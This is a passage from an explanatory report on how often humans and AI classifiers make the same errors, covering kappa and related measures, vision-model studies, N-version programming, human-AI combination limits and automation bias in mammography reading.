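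Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive reading of kappa. In their hypothetical case, one agent copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of cases and is right or wrong at random on the rest. If both agents are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. If their accuracies differ, the share also depends on who copies whom. The kappa of 0.40 in the table would fit a machine that copies the person's result on 31% of the photographs, or a person who copies the machine's result on 59%. The difference between these two figures shows how much unequal error rates affect what a single kappa means.

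### Related measures

The simplest alternative is the excess joint error, which is the observed rate of joint errors minus the rate that chance predicts. If J is the share of joint errors, h the person's error rate and e the machine's, it equals J − he. Statisticians call this quantity a covariance. In the table it is 0.033 − 0.005 = 0.028, or 28 more joint errors per 1,000 photographs than independent agents would make. Kappa is the same quantity on a different scale:

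κ = 2(J − he) / (h + e − 2he)

The size of the excess depends heavily on the error rates. If two agents are each wrong on 1% of cases, the excess cannot be above 1 percentage point, even if they fail on exactly the same cases.

The correlation phi is also based on the excess. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two lists of right and wrong marks, and it equals the excess divided by the square root of h(1 − h)e(1 − e). In the example, phi is 0.43, slightly above kappa, and could not exceed 0.69. The two measures are the same when the error rates are equal. Otherwise kappa is closer to zero, because it counts a difference in accuracy as disagreement. Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out of their 2020 paper, citing earlier work that found it unsuitable for measuring agreement. That is a good reason to avoid it when testing whether two agents behave alike, but phi seems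 a reasonable choice for a tester who only wants to know whether their errors coincide.

None of these measures accounts for which wrong answer an agent gives. If the person calls a photograph of a bus a truck and the machine calls it a horse, kappa counts this as agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses misclassification agreement, a second kappa that compares the wrong labels and is calculated only on the joint errors. Suppose that the person and the machine chose the same wrong label on 22 of the 33 joint errors, and that chance predicted 11 matches from how often each of them used each label. The misclassification agreement would be (22 − 11) / (33 − 11), or 0.50. Kim and colleagues' figures for language models are percentages of the same kind, but they are not corrected for chance.

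Class-level error divergence can compare agents tested on different cases, for example a classifier's errors on one set of photographs and analysts' errors on another. For each true class, such as "bus", the tester works out how each agent's errors are distributed over the wrong labels and compares the two distributions. The tester then averages the differences across classes, giving more weight to classes with more errors. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical, but two agents that both mistake buses for trucks may do so on entirely different buses. The calculation also adds a small constant to every count to avoid zeros, which can make two agents with few errors look more alike than they are.

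| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Error consistency (kappa) | Which wrong answers the agents give, and whether a low value comes from different errors or from unequal error rates |
| Excess joint error | Which wrong answers the agents give, and how large the excess is compared with the most that their error rates allow |
| Correlation (phi) | Which wrong answers the agents give, and part of the difference in their accuracy |
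| Misclassification agreement | All cases that only one agent gets wrong |
| Class-level error divergence | Whether the errors fall on the same cases, and how many errors each agent makes |

The last two measures suit tasks with many possible answers. In a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a scan shows cancer, each case has only one wrong answer, so two readers who are both wrong always give the same answer.

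### From the first comparisons to larger models

Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 comparison used ordinary photographs and three kinds of altered picture: line drawings, silhouettes and "cue-conflict" images. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a car's outline filled with dog fur. Ten people classified the altered pictures into 16 categories after seeing each for a fifth of a second. The machines were convolutional networks, which build their answer from small patches of a picture. All were trained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

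On the 1,280 cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. A network modelled on the primate visual system had a similar kappa with people, 0.066, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. The highest kappa between any two networks was 0.793, although one had 121 layers and the other 18. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks probably use very different strategies.

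The much larger 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures and compared them with the answers of 52 models. The best models now matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets. Models trained on very large datasets also agreed with people almost as often as two people agreed with each other, but a gap reappeared after the correction for chance.

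The gap varied between sets. On 12 of them, including pictures with noise, low contrast or rotation, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. On the other five, which were sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures, accuracy predicted kappa almost perfectly. On these five sets, models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures came closest to people. But one model trained on 300 million pictures had a low kappa with people, even though it was more accurate than they were overall.

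The 2021 study also helps to explain why Liu and colleagues' retrained classifiers still resembled each other. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar pictures learn the same shortcuts, such as recognising tanks by the snow around them. They predicted that two copies of one design trained on very different pictures would differ more than two different designs trained on the same pictures, and they report evidence for this. Liu and colleagues changed the labels and the designs but not the pictures. A buyer who wants a second machine that makes different errors should therefore ask what it learned from as well as how it works.

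### Recent models and harder pictures

Older tests used blurred and noisy pictures, but by 2025 models were learning from web pictures that included similar ones, so good results on these tests may reflect that training. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions that the web is unlikely to contain. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small stickers. Each distortion has five levels of intensity.

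Li and colleagues collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a laboratory and tested 58 models. Averaged over the distortions, the best model was right 67.5% of the time, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. People remained competitive on the mosaics but fell far behind on the stickers. At the highest level, stickers covered about 92% of the object, and some models probably used what remained of the background to answer correctly.

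Higher accuracy did not bring the errors closer to people's. Kappa between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the chart's caption, but from 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's main text. Li and colleagues note that older models had about the same kappa on other pictures. They showed each picture to only one person, so their data cannot show how well two people would have agreed on it.

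Xu and colleagues reused the human answers from 2021 to address a different problem. Distortion strength is hard to compare across types because a given amount of blur has no equivalent amount of noise. Xu and colleagues therefore graded each distortion by how far it lowered people's accuracy, measured in standard deviations of people's normal performance. This produced four groups, from nearly undistorted pictures to ones that people could not recognise at all. People did no better than guessing in 11 of the 65 distorted conditions. Xu and colleagues left the unrecognisable group out of the comparison with machines because there is little to learn from comparing two sets of guesses.

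Xu and colleagues tested 31 models on 14 of the 17 sets. The models were convolutional networks, vision transformers (which can directly relate distant parts of a picture), and vision-language models (which learn from pictures together with text). To rank them, Xu and colleagues averaged each model's kappa and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people.

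| Distortion | Families with more human-like errors | Family with less human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Vision-language models and convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Severe | Vision-language models and vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for convolutional networks and transformers, but the statistical tests in its results support the order shown here. The change may occur because convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, which survives mild but not severe distortion. With heavy blur or noise, their kappa with people fell almost to zero.

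No model came close to human-human agreement overall, though the result depends partly on the measure. Under mild distortion, several models approached the human level of misclassification agreement, so when a model and a person were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer almost as often as two people did. At very low contrast, people and models largely agreed on which pictures were too hard but made different guesses about them.

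Changes in how classifiers rank by error overlap with people matter more to a tester than any single overlap value. A classifier chosen because its errors differ from people's on slightly hazy photographs may, in thick fog, make errors more like people's than its rivals do. Testers therefore have to measure overlap in each condition in which people will use the system.

### Too few errors

Kappa works badly when errors are scarce. If only one agent makes errors, kappa is zero no matter how many it makes, and if neither makes any, kappa is undefined. In their 2020 study, Geirhos and colleagues relied mainly on altered pictures because people and networks were both about 96% accurate on ordinary photographs.

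Even without such extremes, estimates vary widely from sample to sample. Klein and colleagues measure this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw cases at random from the test results, allowing repeats, until they have a new sample of the original size, then recalculate kappa. They repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. In their simulations with 400 cases, this range was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021. The range narrows slowly as cases are added. For the 1,000 photographs in the invented table, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.30 to 0.50, because the estimate depends on just 33 joint errors.

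When Klein and colleagues applied the method to the 2021 data, the main conclusion that people agree more with each other than models agree with people still held. The ranking of models was much less certain, because each model's uncertainty range overlapped with those of its neighbours. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely models resemble the brain and human behaviour, any of the top ten models could have been second best on this measure. Brain-Score had not kept the models' answers to individual pictures, so Klein and colleagues had to estimate the ranges for its models indirectly. A tester who stores only summary scores would have the same problem.

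This uncertainty also affects Xu and colleagues' ranking, which uses the same human answers, usually from four people per condition. Their tests compare many models but do not account for how much the result might change with four different people. The difference between model families under severe distortion is probably real, since convolutional networks fell so far behind, but any one model's exact rank means little.

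Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 cases per agent and an accuracy of about 75%, and never more than 90%. They also show that if people are right half the time, kappa equals the share of results that a machine would have to copy from them, whatever the machine's accuracy. At the recommended 75%, however, kappa does depend on the machine's accuracy. A machine that copies 40% of people's results would have a kappa of 0.50 if it were 90% accurate, but only 0.33 if it were 60% accurate. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in part of their work by comparing agents on a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

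Harder cases make kappa more precise, but the number of joint errors on a set of difficult photographs is a poor guide to how many will occur in a normal week. A tester who needs both figures should use difficult cases to compare error profiles and an ordinary sample to count joint errors.

### Mixed difficulty

Combining easy and hard cases can produce a positive kappa even when two agents fail independently within each group. Suppose that a person and a machine each get 2% of 500 clear photographs wrong and 38% of 500 foggy ones. Each is wrong on 20% of all the photographs, so we would expect both to be wrong on 40 of the 1,000 by chance. But if their errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong on about 72, nearly all of them foggy, and kappa will be 0.20 simply because both do worse in fog.

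In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues reduced this effect by calculating kappa separately for each level of distortion and then averaging. Li and colleagues instead compared each model with the human answers across all levels at once. Their range of 0.15 to 0.45 may therefore partly reflect the mixture of levels, so its similarity to the earlier range is weaker evidence than it looks.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. The mixture is a source of error for a psychologist who wants to know whether people and machines see in the same way, but an operator has to deal with the 72 joint errors whatever their cause. Separating the groups is still useful, because a kappa from one mixture of clear and foggy days will not hold for another.

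The difficulty of a case also depends on how long people can look at it. The 2021 study gave people a fifth of a second per picture, for a fair comparison with networks that process a picture in a single pass. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time. Li and colleagues allowed two and a half seconds. An analyst who has several minutes and can zoom in might make fewer errors than either group, and on different photographs.

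### The human baseline

A kappa of 0.30 between a person and a machine is hard to interpret without the kappa between two people on the same cases. If two people reach only 0.33, the machine's errors are about as similar to a person's as another person's would be. If two people reach 0.70, the machine's errors are quite different from a person's. Testers therefore need at least two people to answer every case, which Li and colleagues' design did not provide.

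The baseline can favour people unfairly. Klein and colleagues point out that two people's accuracies are usually closer to each other than to a machine's, so their kappa has a higher limit. On the silhouettes in the 2020 study, people averaged 75% accuracy and networks 54%. A person and a network with those accuracies could not have a kappa above about 0.56. This limit can exaggerate the gap, but it does not explain values near zero, such as those for line drawings and cue-conflict images.

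The choice of people also matters. Li and colleagues recruited university students, who may be suitable for recognising cats and boats but would be poor stand-ins for radiologists or image analysts. A baseline from the intended users also shows whether the machine would share fewer errors with the first reader than a second human reader would.

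## How shared errors limit the combined system

When a person and a machine both get a case wrong, choosing between their answers cannot correct the error. A combined system that always adopts one of their answers will therefore be wrong at least as often as both are wrong on the same case.

To calculate that share, mark every error as 1 and every correct answer as 0. The product of the two marks is 1 only when both parties are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate J. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Hence, with h as the person's error rate and e as the machine's:

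J = he + covariance

The covariance is the excess joint error from the previous section, which accounts for 28 of the 33 joint errors among the 1,000 photographs.

### Cases that are hard for both

A covariance can arise even if the person and the machine never see each other's answers. Let h(x) be the chance that the person gets case x wrong, and e(x) the chance that the machine does. If they work separately, they are both wrong on that case with probability h(x)e(x). Averaging over all cases gives:

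J = he + cov(h(x), e(x))

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the person tend to be hard for the machine too, as with the clear and foggy photographs in the previous section.

A conventional classifier normally gives the same answer each time for the same photograph, so its e(x) is either 0 or 1. The covariance then depends on whether people do worse on the photographs that the classifier gets wrong. In the 1,000-photograph example, the person is wrong on 66% of the photographs the classifier gets wrong and on 7% of the rest.

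### Independently written programs

Software engineers encountered the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the method to 1978. If three versions each failed independently once in 1,000 runs, two or more would fail on the same run only about three times in a million runs.

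Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

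Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If all 27 had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, eight would fail together only about once in five billion tests. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99% confidence level, according to a passage Ganssle quotes on his embedded software blog.

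The experiment covered one problem and used student programmers. It also counted a failure if any of 241 outputs, most of them intermediate results, was wrong, so programs that failed together did not necessarily give the same wrong answer. But the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which suggests that shared difficulty was at least part of why programs failed together.

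A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 shows how this works. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is:

average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

A variance is never negative, so on average these programs fail together at least as often as they would by chance. They fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

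Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by two different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative. The same formula applies to a person and a machine. Suppose the person again gets 2% of 500 clear photographs and 38% of 500 foggy ones wrong, but the machine, because of glare, gets 38% of the clear ones and 2% of the foggy ones wrong. Both would be wrong on only about 8 photographs, compared with 40 if their errors were independent.

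Testers cannot always measure the covariance. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. According to Shape of Code, language models have made code cheap enough for people to try N-version programming again. But Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, which is a reason not to count on independence there either.

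### A radiologist and a computer aid

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies these ideas to breast screening. In its case study, software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a radiologist decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The analysis covers missed cancers but not false alarms.

When a reader examines the X-ray alone and then looks at the software's marks, a feature goes unnoticed only if both miss it, so the joint error formula applies to noticing features. The reader must still judge correctly whether a noticed feature is cancer.

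Strigini and colleagues did not think this model was safe to use. Readers may not separate noticing a feature from judging it, and they may judge a feature differently if the software marked it. Their more general model therefore uses two miss rates for the reader, one for cancers the software marked and one for cancers it did not. They illustrated it with invented figures that they considered realistic in order of magnitude.

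| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers in ordinary use | 90% | 10% |
| Software fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses a cancer that the software marked | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses a cancer that the software did not mark | 18% | 90% |

With these figures, the reader using the software misses 18.9% of cancers. Suppose the developers can reduce the software's misses tenfold, but only for one type of cancer. Improving it on easy cancers would lower its own miss rate from 10.4% to 4.7%, while improving it on difficult ones would lower the rate only to 6.7%. The reader would miss 18.7% of cancers using the software improved on easy cancers and 17.1% using the software improved on difficult ones, so the version that is less accurate on its own gives the better combined result.

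The reason is that the reader usually finds easy cancers without help. A missing mark raises the reader's miss rate by 4 percentage points on easy cancers and by 50 points on difficult ones. If t(x) is this increase for cancers of type x, then:

system misses = reader's average miss rate with correct marks + e × average of t(x) + cov(e(x), t(x))

Here e is the software's miss rate. In the example, the three terms are 16.6%, 0.9% and 1.4%. The first is the share of cancers the reader would miss even with perfect software. The third, the covariance, adds more misses than the second because the software fails most often where its failure does the most harm.

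This is one way a less reliable algorithm could produce a more reliable system, as claimed in Seoul. A tester who wants to use this mechanism needs to interpret t(x) carefully, because a large value may mean that the marks help, or only that the group mixes easy cancers that both the reader and the software find with hard ones that both miss. Strigini and colleagues also note that readers may become less attentive if the software improves, which would change their own miss rates.

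### The most that choosing can add

The cases where only one party is right determine how much a combined system can gain by choosing between the person's answer and the machine's. Opportunity (Ω) is the share of cases where the person is right and the machine is wrong, and risk (R) is the share where the machine is right and the person is wrong. If J is the share where both are wrong, the machine's error rate is J + Ω and the person's is J + R.

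A perfect chooser would always pick the correct answer when the two parties disagree, so its error rate would be J. The better party's error rate is J plus the smaller of Ω and R. The most that choosing can add is therefore:

gain over the better party = min(Ω, R)

The table compares the earlier example with what would happen if the same person and machine made independent errors.

| For 1,000 photographs | Errors as in the example | Independent errors |
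|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 33 | 5 |
| Only the person right (Ω) | 17 | 45 |
| Only the machine right (R) | 67 | 95 |
| Perfect chooser's error rate | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Greatest gain over the machine | 1.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Share of disagreements a real chooser must get right to match the machine | 80% | 68% |

The last row shows why a real chooser gains less than a perfect one. A real chooser has to work out which party is right without knowing the answer. Always siding with the machine would be correct in 67 of the 84 disagreements, or 80%, so a chooser has to do better than that to improve on the machine alone. A chooser that got 75% of each kind of disagreement right would correct about 13 of the machine's errors and add about 17 new ones, raising the error rate from 5% to 5.4%. With independent errors, the same chooser would lower it to 4%.

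Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive general conditions for a combined system to do better than both the person and the machine. They start with systems that never overturn an answer on which the two agree. Such a system does better than both if and only if it is right more often than wrong when it sides with the person against the machine, and also when it sides with the machine against the person.

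These conditions follow almost directly from counting errors. When the person and the machine disagree, following the person removes an error if the person is right and adds one if the machine is right. The combined system therefore beats the machine alone only if it removes more errors than it adds. A tester can use the conditions to decide what to count, but not to work out how to help people choose well between the two answers.

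People can also reconsider a case and reject an answer that both they and the AI gave. This can take a system beyond min(Ω, R), provided that they correct more shared errors than they change shared correct answers to wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues therefore also give a version of their conditions that includes these changes.

The conditions were applied to seven clinical data sets in which doctors gave an answer, saw the machine's and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the final decisions were more accurate than both the doctors' first answers and the machine's. In one of these three, on bowel lesions, always choosing the correct answer when either the doctor or the machine had it could have added about 10 percentage points to the doctors' 77% accuracy. The doctors gained about 3 points, and part of that came from correcting answers that both they and the machine had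 got wrong.

In the four unsuccessful cases, the machine was more accurate than the doctors. The reported counts suggest that the larger problem was doctors keeping their own wrong answers when the machine was right, although Campagner and colleagues blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. Doctors who were right usually kept their answer when the machine was wrong. In a study of potential bleeding, doctors kept 410 of 485 correct answers against wrong advice, but also 649 of 1,025 wrong answers against correct advice.

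### Confidence and double counting

One way to choose between a person's answer and an AI system's is to compare how confident each is. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers et al., 2022) presents a statistical model that does this. The model treats each answer and its confidence as noisy evidence about the correct label, and estimates how strongly the person's evidence and the system's are correlated. If an analyst hesitantly chooses "truck" and a classifier gives "bus" with high confidence, the model will usually favour "bus", unless the classifier's confidence has been a poor guide to its accuracy.

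The model also compares a mixed pair with two people or two machines. A less accurate partner can improve the combined result more than a more accurate one if its errors are less correlated with the other party's. Low correlation makes a gain possible, but the confidence ratings must also help identify which party is right.

People who combine evidence in their heads may not allow for correlation between errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one flag is known, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. But if they always flag the same patients, the second flag adds no information and the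 chance remains 6.5%, though a doctor who assumed independence would put it at 83%.

Amin and colleagues model a person and a machine that each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging clues from a common pool. The overlap λ is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. A person who treats all the machine's clues as new counts the shared ones twice, a mistake Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

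The effect depends on λ and on precision, which is the inverse of the variance of an estimate's error. Suppose the person's information and what everyone knows beforehand each have a precision of 1. Working alone, the person then has an expected squared error of 0.50, and a machine with a precision of 0.6 has one of 0.63. If λ is 0.2, a person who uses the machine's advice has an error of 0.42, lower than either has alone. If λ is 0.8, the same advice raises the person's error to 0.53.

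When λ is below one half, advice always helps a person who neglects the correlation. Above one half, advice harms that person unless the machine is precise enough. Above a higher cutoff, 0.75 in this example, the person with advice can never do better than both the person alone and the machine alone. Below that cutoff they can, but only until the machine becomes precise enough to do better without the person.

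Amin and colleagues' model does not guarantee their conclusion that machines will eventually do better alone if the machines keep improving and people do not learn to use them better. The machine can use only the clues accessible to it, and if these are worth less than what the person knows, it will never do better alone. The model also has not been tested on people, so its cutoffs are predictions that a tester cannot apply as thresholds.

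### When the machine's accuracy is unknown

Steyvers and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that the accuracies and correlations are known. Someone using a new language model may not know them. A scientist, for example, can easily collect the model's forecasts for hundreds of possible experiments and compare them with their own, but would have to run the experiments to find out which forecasts are right.

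In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when such a person can be sure of benefiting. Their model assumes that the person knows how the two sets of forecasts are related, but not exactly how closely the machine's forecasts follow the truth. The person can guarantee an improvement if the covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth meets some minimum and the machine's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. With a negative correlation, the machine tends to forecast too low when the person forecasts too high.

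If the errors are positively correlated, the condition is stricter:

largest possible error covariance < minimum covariance with the truth × share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is error

The more accurate the person is, the less shared error this condition allows. If only 20% of the variance in the person's forecasts is error, the error covariance must be less than a fifth of the machine's minimum covariance with the truth. This is the condition for a guaranteed benefit, but someone who knows the machine's actual accuracy can benefit from any useful information it adds, even if the two share some errors.

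Byun and Wilder looked for the favourable error structure in forecasts by people and by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. Telling the model to reason differently from people made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

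In that one case, prompting the model for contrarian reasoning changed the correlation on the social science forecasts to −0.34. The model's squared error rose by about 23%, yet combining its forecasts with people's gave an error about 6% lower than that of the best forecast based on people alone. Here too, a less accurate model was more useful because it made different errors.

The ForecastBench correlation should be read with caution. The questions have yes-or-no outcomes, so always answering 50% would give a mean squared error of 0.25. People's error was 0.51 and the model's was 0.45. Both are surprisingly high, and something unusual about the data may have affected both. As with Spiro's forecasts, some of the correlation also arises because people and the model faced the same unpredictable events. The social science result is better evidence that people and models share errors, though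 to a much smaller extent.

### A proposed correlation threshold

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) claims that above a certain correlation, no method based on answers and confidence can beat the better party, but its formula does not support this as a general rule. With a general threshold, testers could measure the correlation and reject a combination before trying it.

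For two parties with the same accuracy a, the formula for the threshold reduces to a²/(1 − a). This gives 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 3.2 at 80%. The second value is meaningless because a correlation cannot exceed 1, and the paper's explanation gives 0.8 instead. The paper also says that nearly perfect parties need a correlation close to zero, but the threshold rises with accuracy under both the formula and the simpler rule that the threshold equals a. A footnote limits the formula to accuracies near chance, where few people would want to use either party.

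Guo and colleagues report that pairs below their threshold gained 4.2% on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. This supports the weaker claim that combining answers helps less when errors are more correlated, which can be true even if there is no point at which gains become impossible.

If both parties have error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint error formula implies that a perfect chooser gains e(1 − e)(1 − ρ) in accuracy over either party alone. This limit falls steadily as the correlation rises and reaches zero only when the two parties fail on exactly the same cases. For two parties that are each 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 3.2 percentage points, and a real chooser may gain much less.

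## How machine advice changes the person's errors

Seeing a machine's output can change which errors a person makes, so a tester can't reliably predict how the two will do together from how often each errs alone. In a British experiment on breast screening, readers using software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray missed 48% of the cancers, while other readers without it missed 32% of the same ones. If readers still found every cancer they would have found unaided, they would never miss more with the software than without it.

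Advice prevents some errors and causes others, so a person's overall error rate can stay much the same while the cases they get wrong change. A tester therefore has to measure the person's errors when they can see the machine's output, and count the cases where the machine is right separately from those where it is wrong.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two common forms. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong directions from the machine, as when an analyst accepts the label "truck" for a bus. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a vehicle after skipping a photograph in which the software flagged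 nothing.

People can side with a machine even when they have good evidence against it. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The system contained no AI, but those who relied on it found it easier to believe in hundreds of thefts than in a software fault.

The opposite fault is to ignore or override good advice, which Kahn and colleagues call a bias against the automation. They trace both faults to the user's experience and confidence, the design of the system, and the organisation's training and rules. A test with well-trained operators may therefore be a poor guide to how a unit that trains its people differently will perform.

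Errors of omission are the easiest to overlook in a test because a log of accepted and rejected recommendations has no entry when the machine fails to raise an alarm. To find these errors, testers need cases with a known target that the machine does not flag.

### Missing prompts in mammography

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) built such a test in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. In an earlier British trial with 50 readers, marks from a program called R2 ImageChecker did not significantly change the share of cancers readers detected or the share of healthy women they recalled. But the program missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it fails.

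Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and chose the cancers so that the program missed 20 of them. The program placed no marks on nine of these and marked only the wrong places on the other 11. They kept the set otherwise similar to those in the trial so that readers would not notice the change. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial then read the cases with the program's marks.

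These readers detected so few cancers that Alberdi and colleagues ran a second study to find out whether the cases were simply hard. Nineteen other readers saw the same cases without any marks. The table gives the share of correct decisions, where "correct" means recalling a woman with cancer or not recalling a healthy one.

| Cases | Readers with the program | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers that the program marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
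| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard. After six experienced readers reviewed the cancers, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding those six cancers, readers with the program found 61% of the cancers and readers without it found 73%, still a significant difference. For cancers the program had not marked, the figures were 33% and 54%.

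Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two studies at random, because they designed the second after seeing the results of the first. The readers with the program also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, whatever the program did. That probably explains part of the gap but not all of it, because the gap was 25 points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones. Lower qualifications are unlikely to explain it, since the group with the program had twice as many radiologists.

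When a program fails to mark an abnormality on an X-ray, the reader might search less thoroughly and never see it. Or the reader might see it but find it ambiguous, and take the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless, although the designers meant the program only to help people notice features, not to judge whether they were harmful.

In the earlier trial, it had been fairly sensible to treat the absence of a mark as evidence that a case was healthy. Each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The readers had learned a rule that no longer suited the cases, and some did not notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program missed the same share of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

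Readers would meet this problem less often in practice than in the experiment, because the program marked about 90% of cancers in an earlier evaluation. If missing or misplaced marks made readers 13 to 25 percentage points more likely to miss the other 10%, they would miss one to three more cancers in every 100, before subtracting any extra cancers the marks helped them find. Those misses could still cancel out much of the program's benefit, and a trial that reported only average detection would not show why.

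Newer AI tools suggest an assessment as well as marking the image, which makes errors of commission possible. Inside Precision Medicine reports a study by researchers in Germany and the Netherlands in which automation bias made radiologists less accurate when they read mammograms with AI advice.

### Learning where a machine fails

With experience, people form an idea of which cases a machine gets wrong. In 2019 experiments, Bansal and colleagues found that people learn this more easily when the errors follow a simple rule and recur reliably. An analyst can soon learn that a classifier fails in fog, but would find it much harder to learn that it fails on about half of the foggy photographs that show parked vehicles from the left. An analyst with an accurate idea of the classifier's errors can check the doubtful labels closely and accept the others quickly.

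An update that improves an AI system's predictions can make the human-AI team perform worse by increasing over-reliance, according to Bansal's 2019 work, cited by Amin and colleagues. This happens when the new version makes fewer errors overall but makes some of them on cases where users have learned to trust the system.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 photographs, and all 100 are foggy. The analyst checks only foggy photographs and corrects 80 of the errors, which leaves 20. An updated version mislabels only 60 photographs, but 40 of these are clear. If the analyst still checks only foggy photographs and still corrects 80% of the errors in them, they will correct 16 of the 20 foggy errors and none of the 40 clear ones. The classifier's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but the number of errors the analyst misses has risen from 20 to 44. This invented example leaves out cases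 where the analyst wrongly overrides a correct label.

A tester can look for this danger before involving any users by counting the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, of which the example has 40. The next step is to try the update on people who have used the old version, because newcomers have no habits to unlearn. How long the harm lasts will depend on whether users find out about the errors they let through, and a radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for years.

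The new cases in the mammography experiment had much the same effect as an update, although the program had not changed. Using a classifier in a new region or season could have a similar effect.

### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks and scales differed, so the paper converts each comparison to Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of results. A positive g means the combination did better.

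| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Against the better, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Against the better, creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Against the better, where people were stronger | +0.46 |
| Against the better, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |

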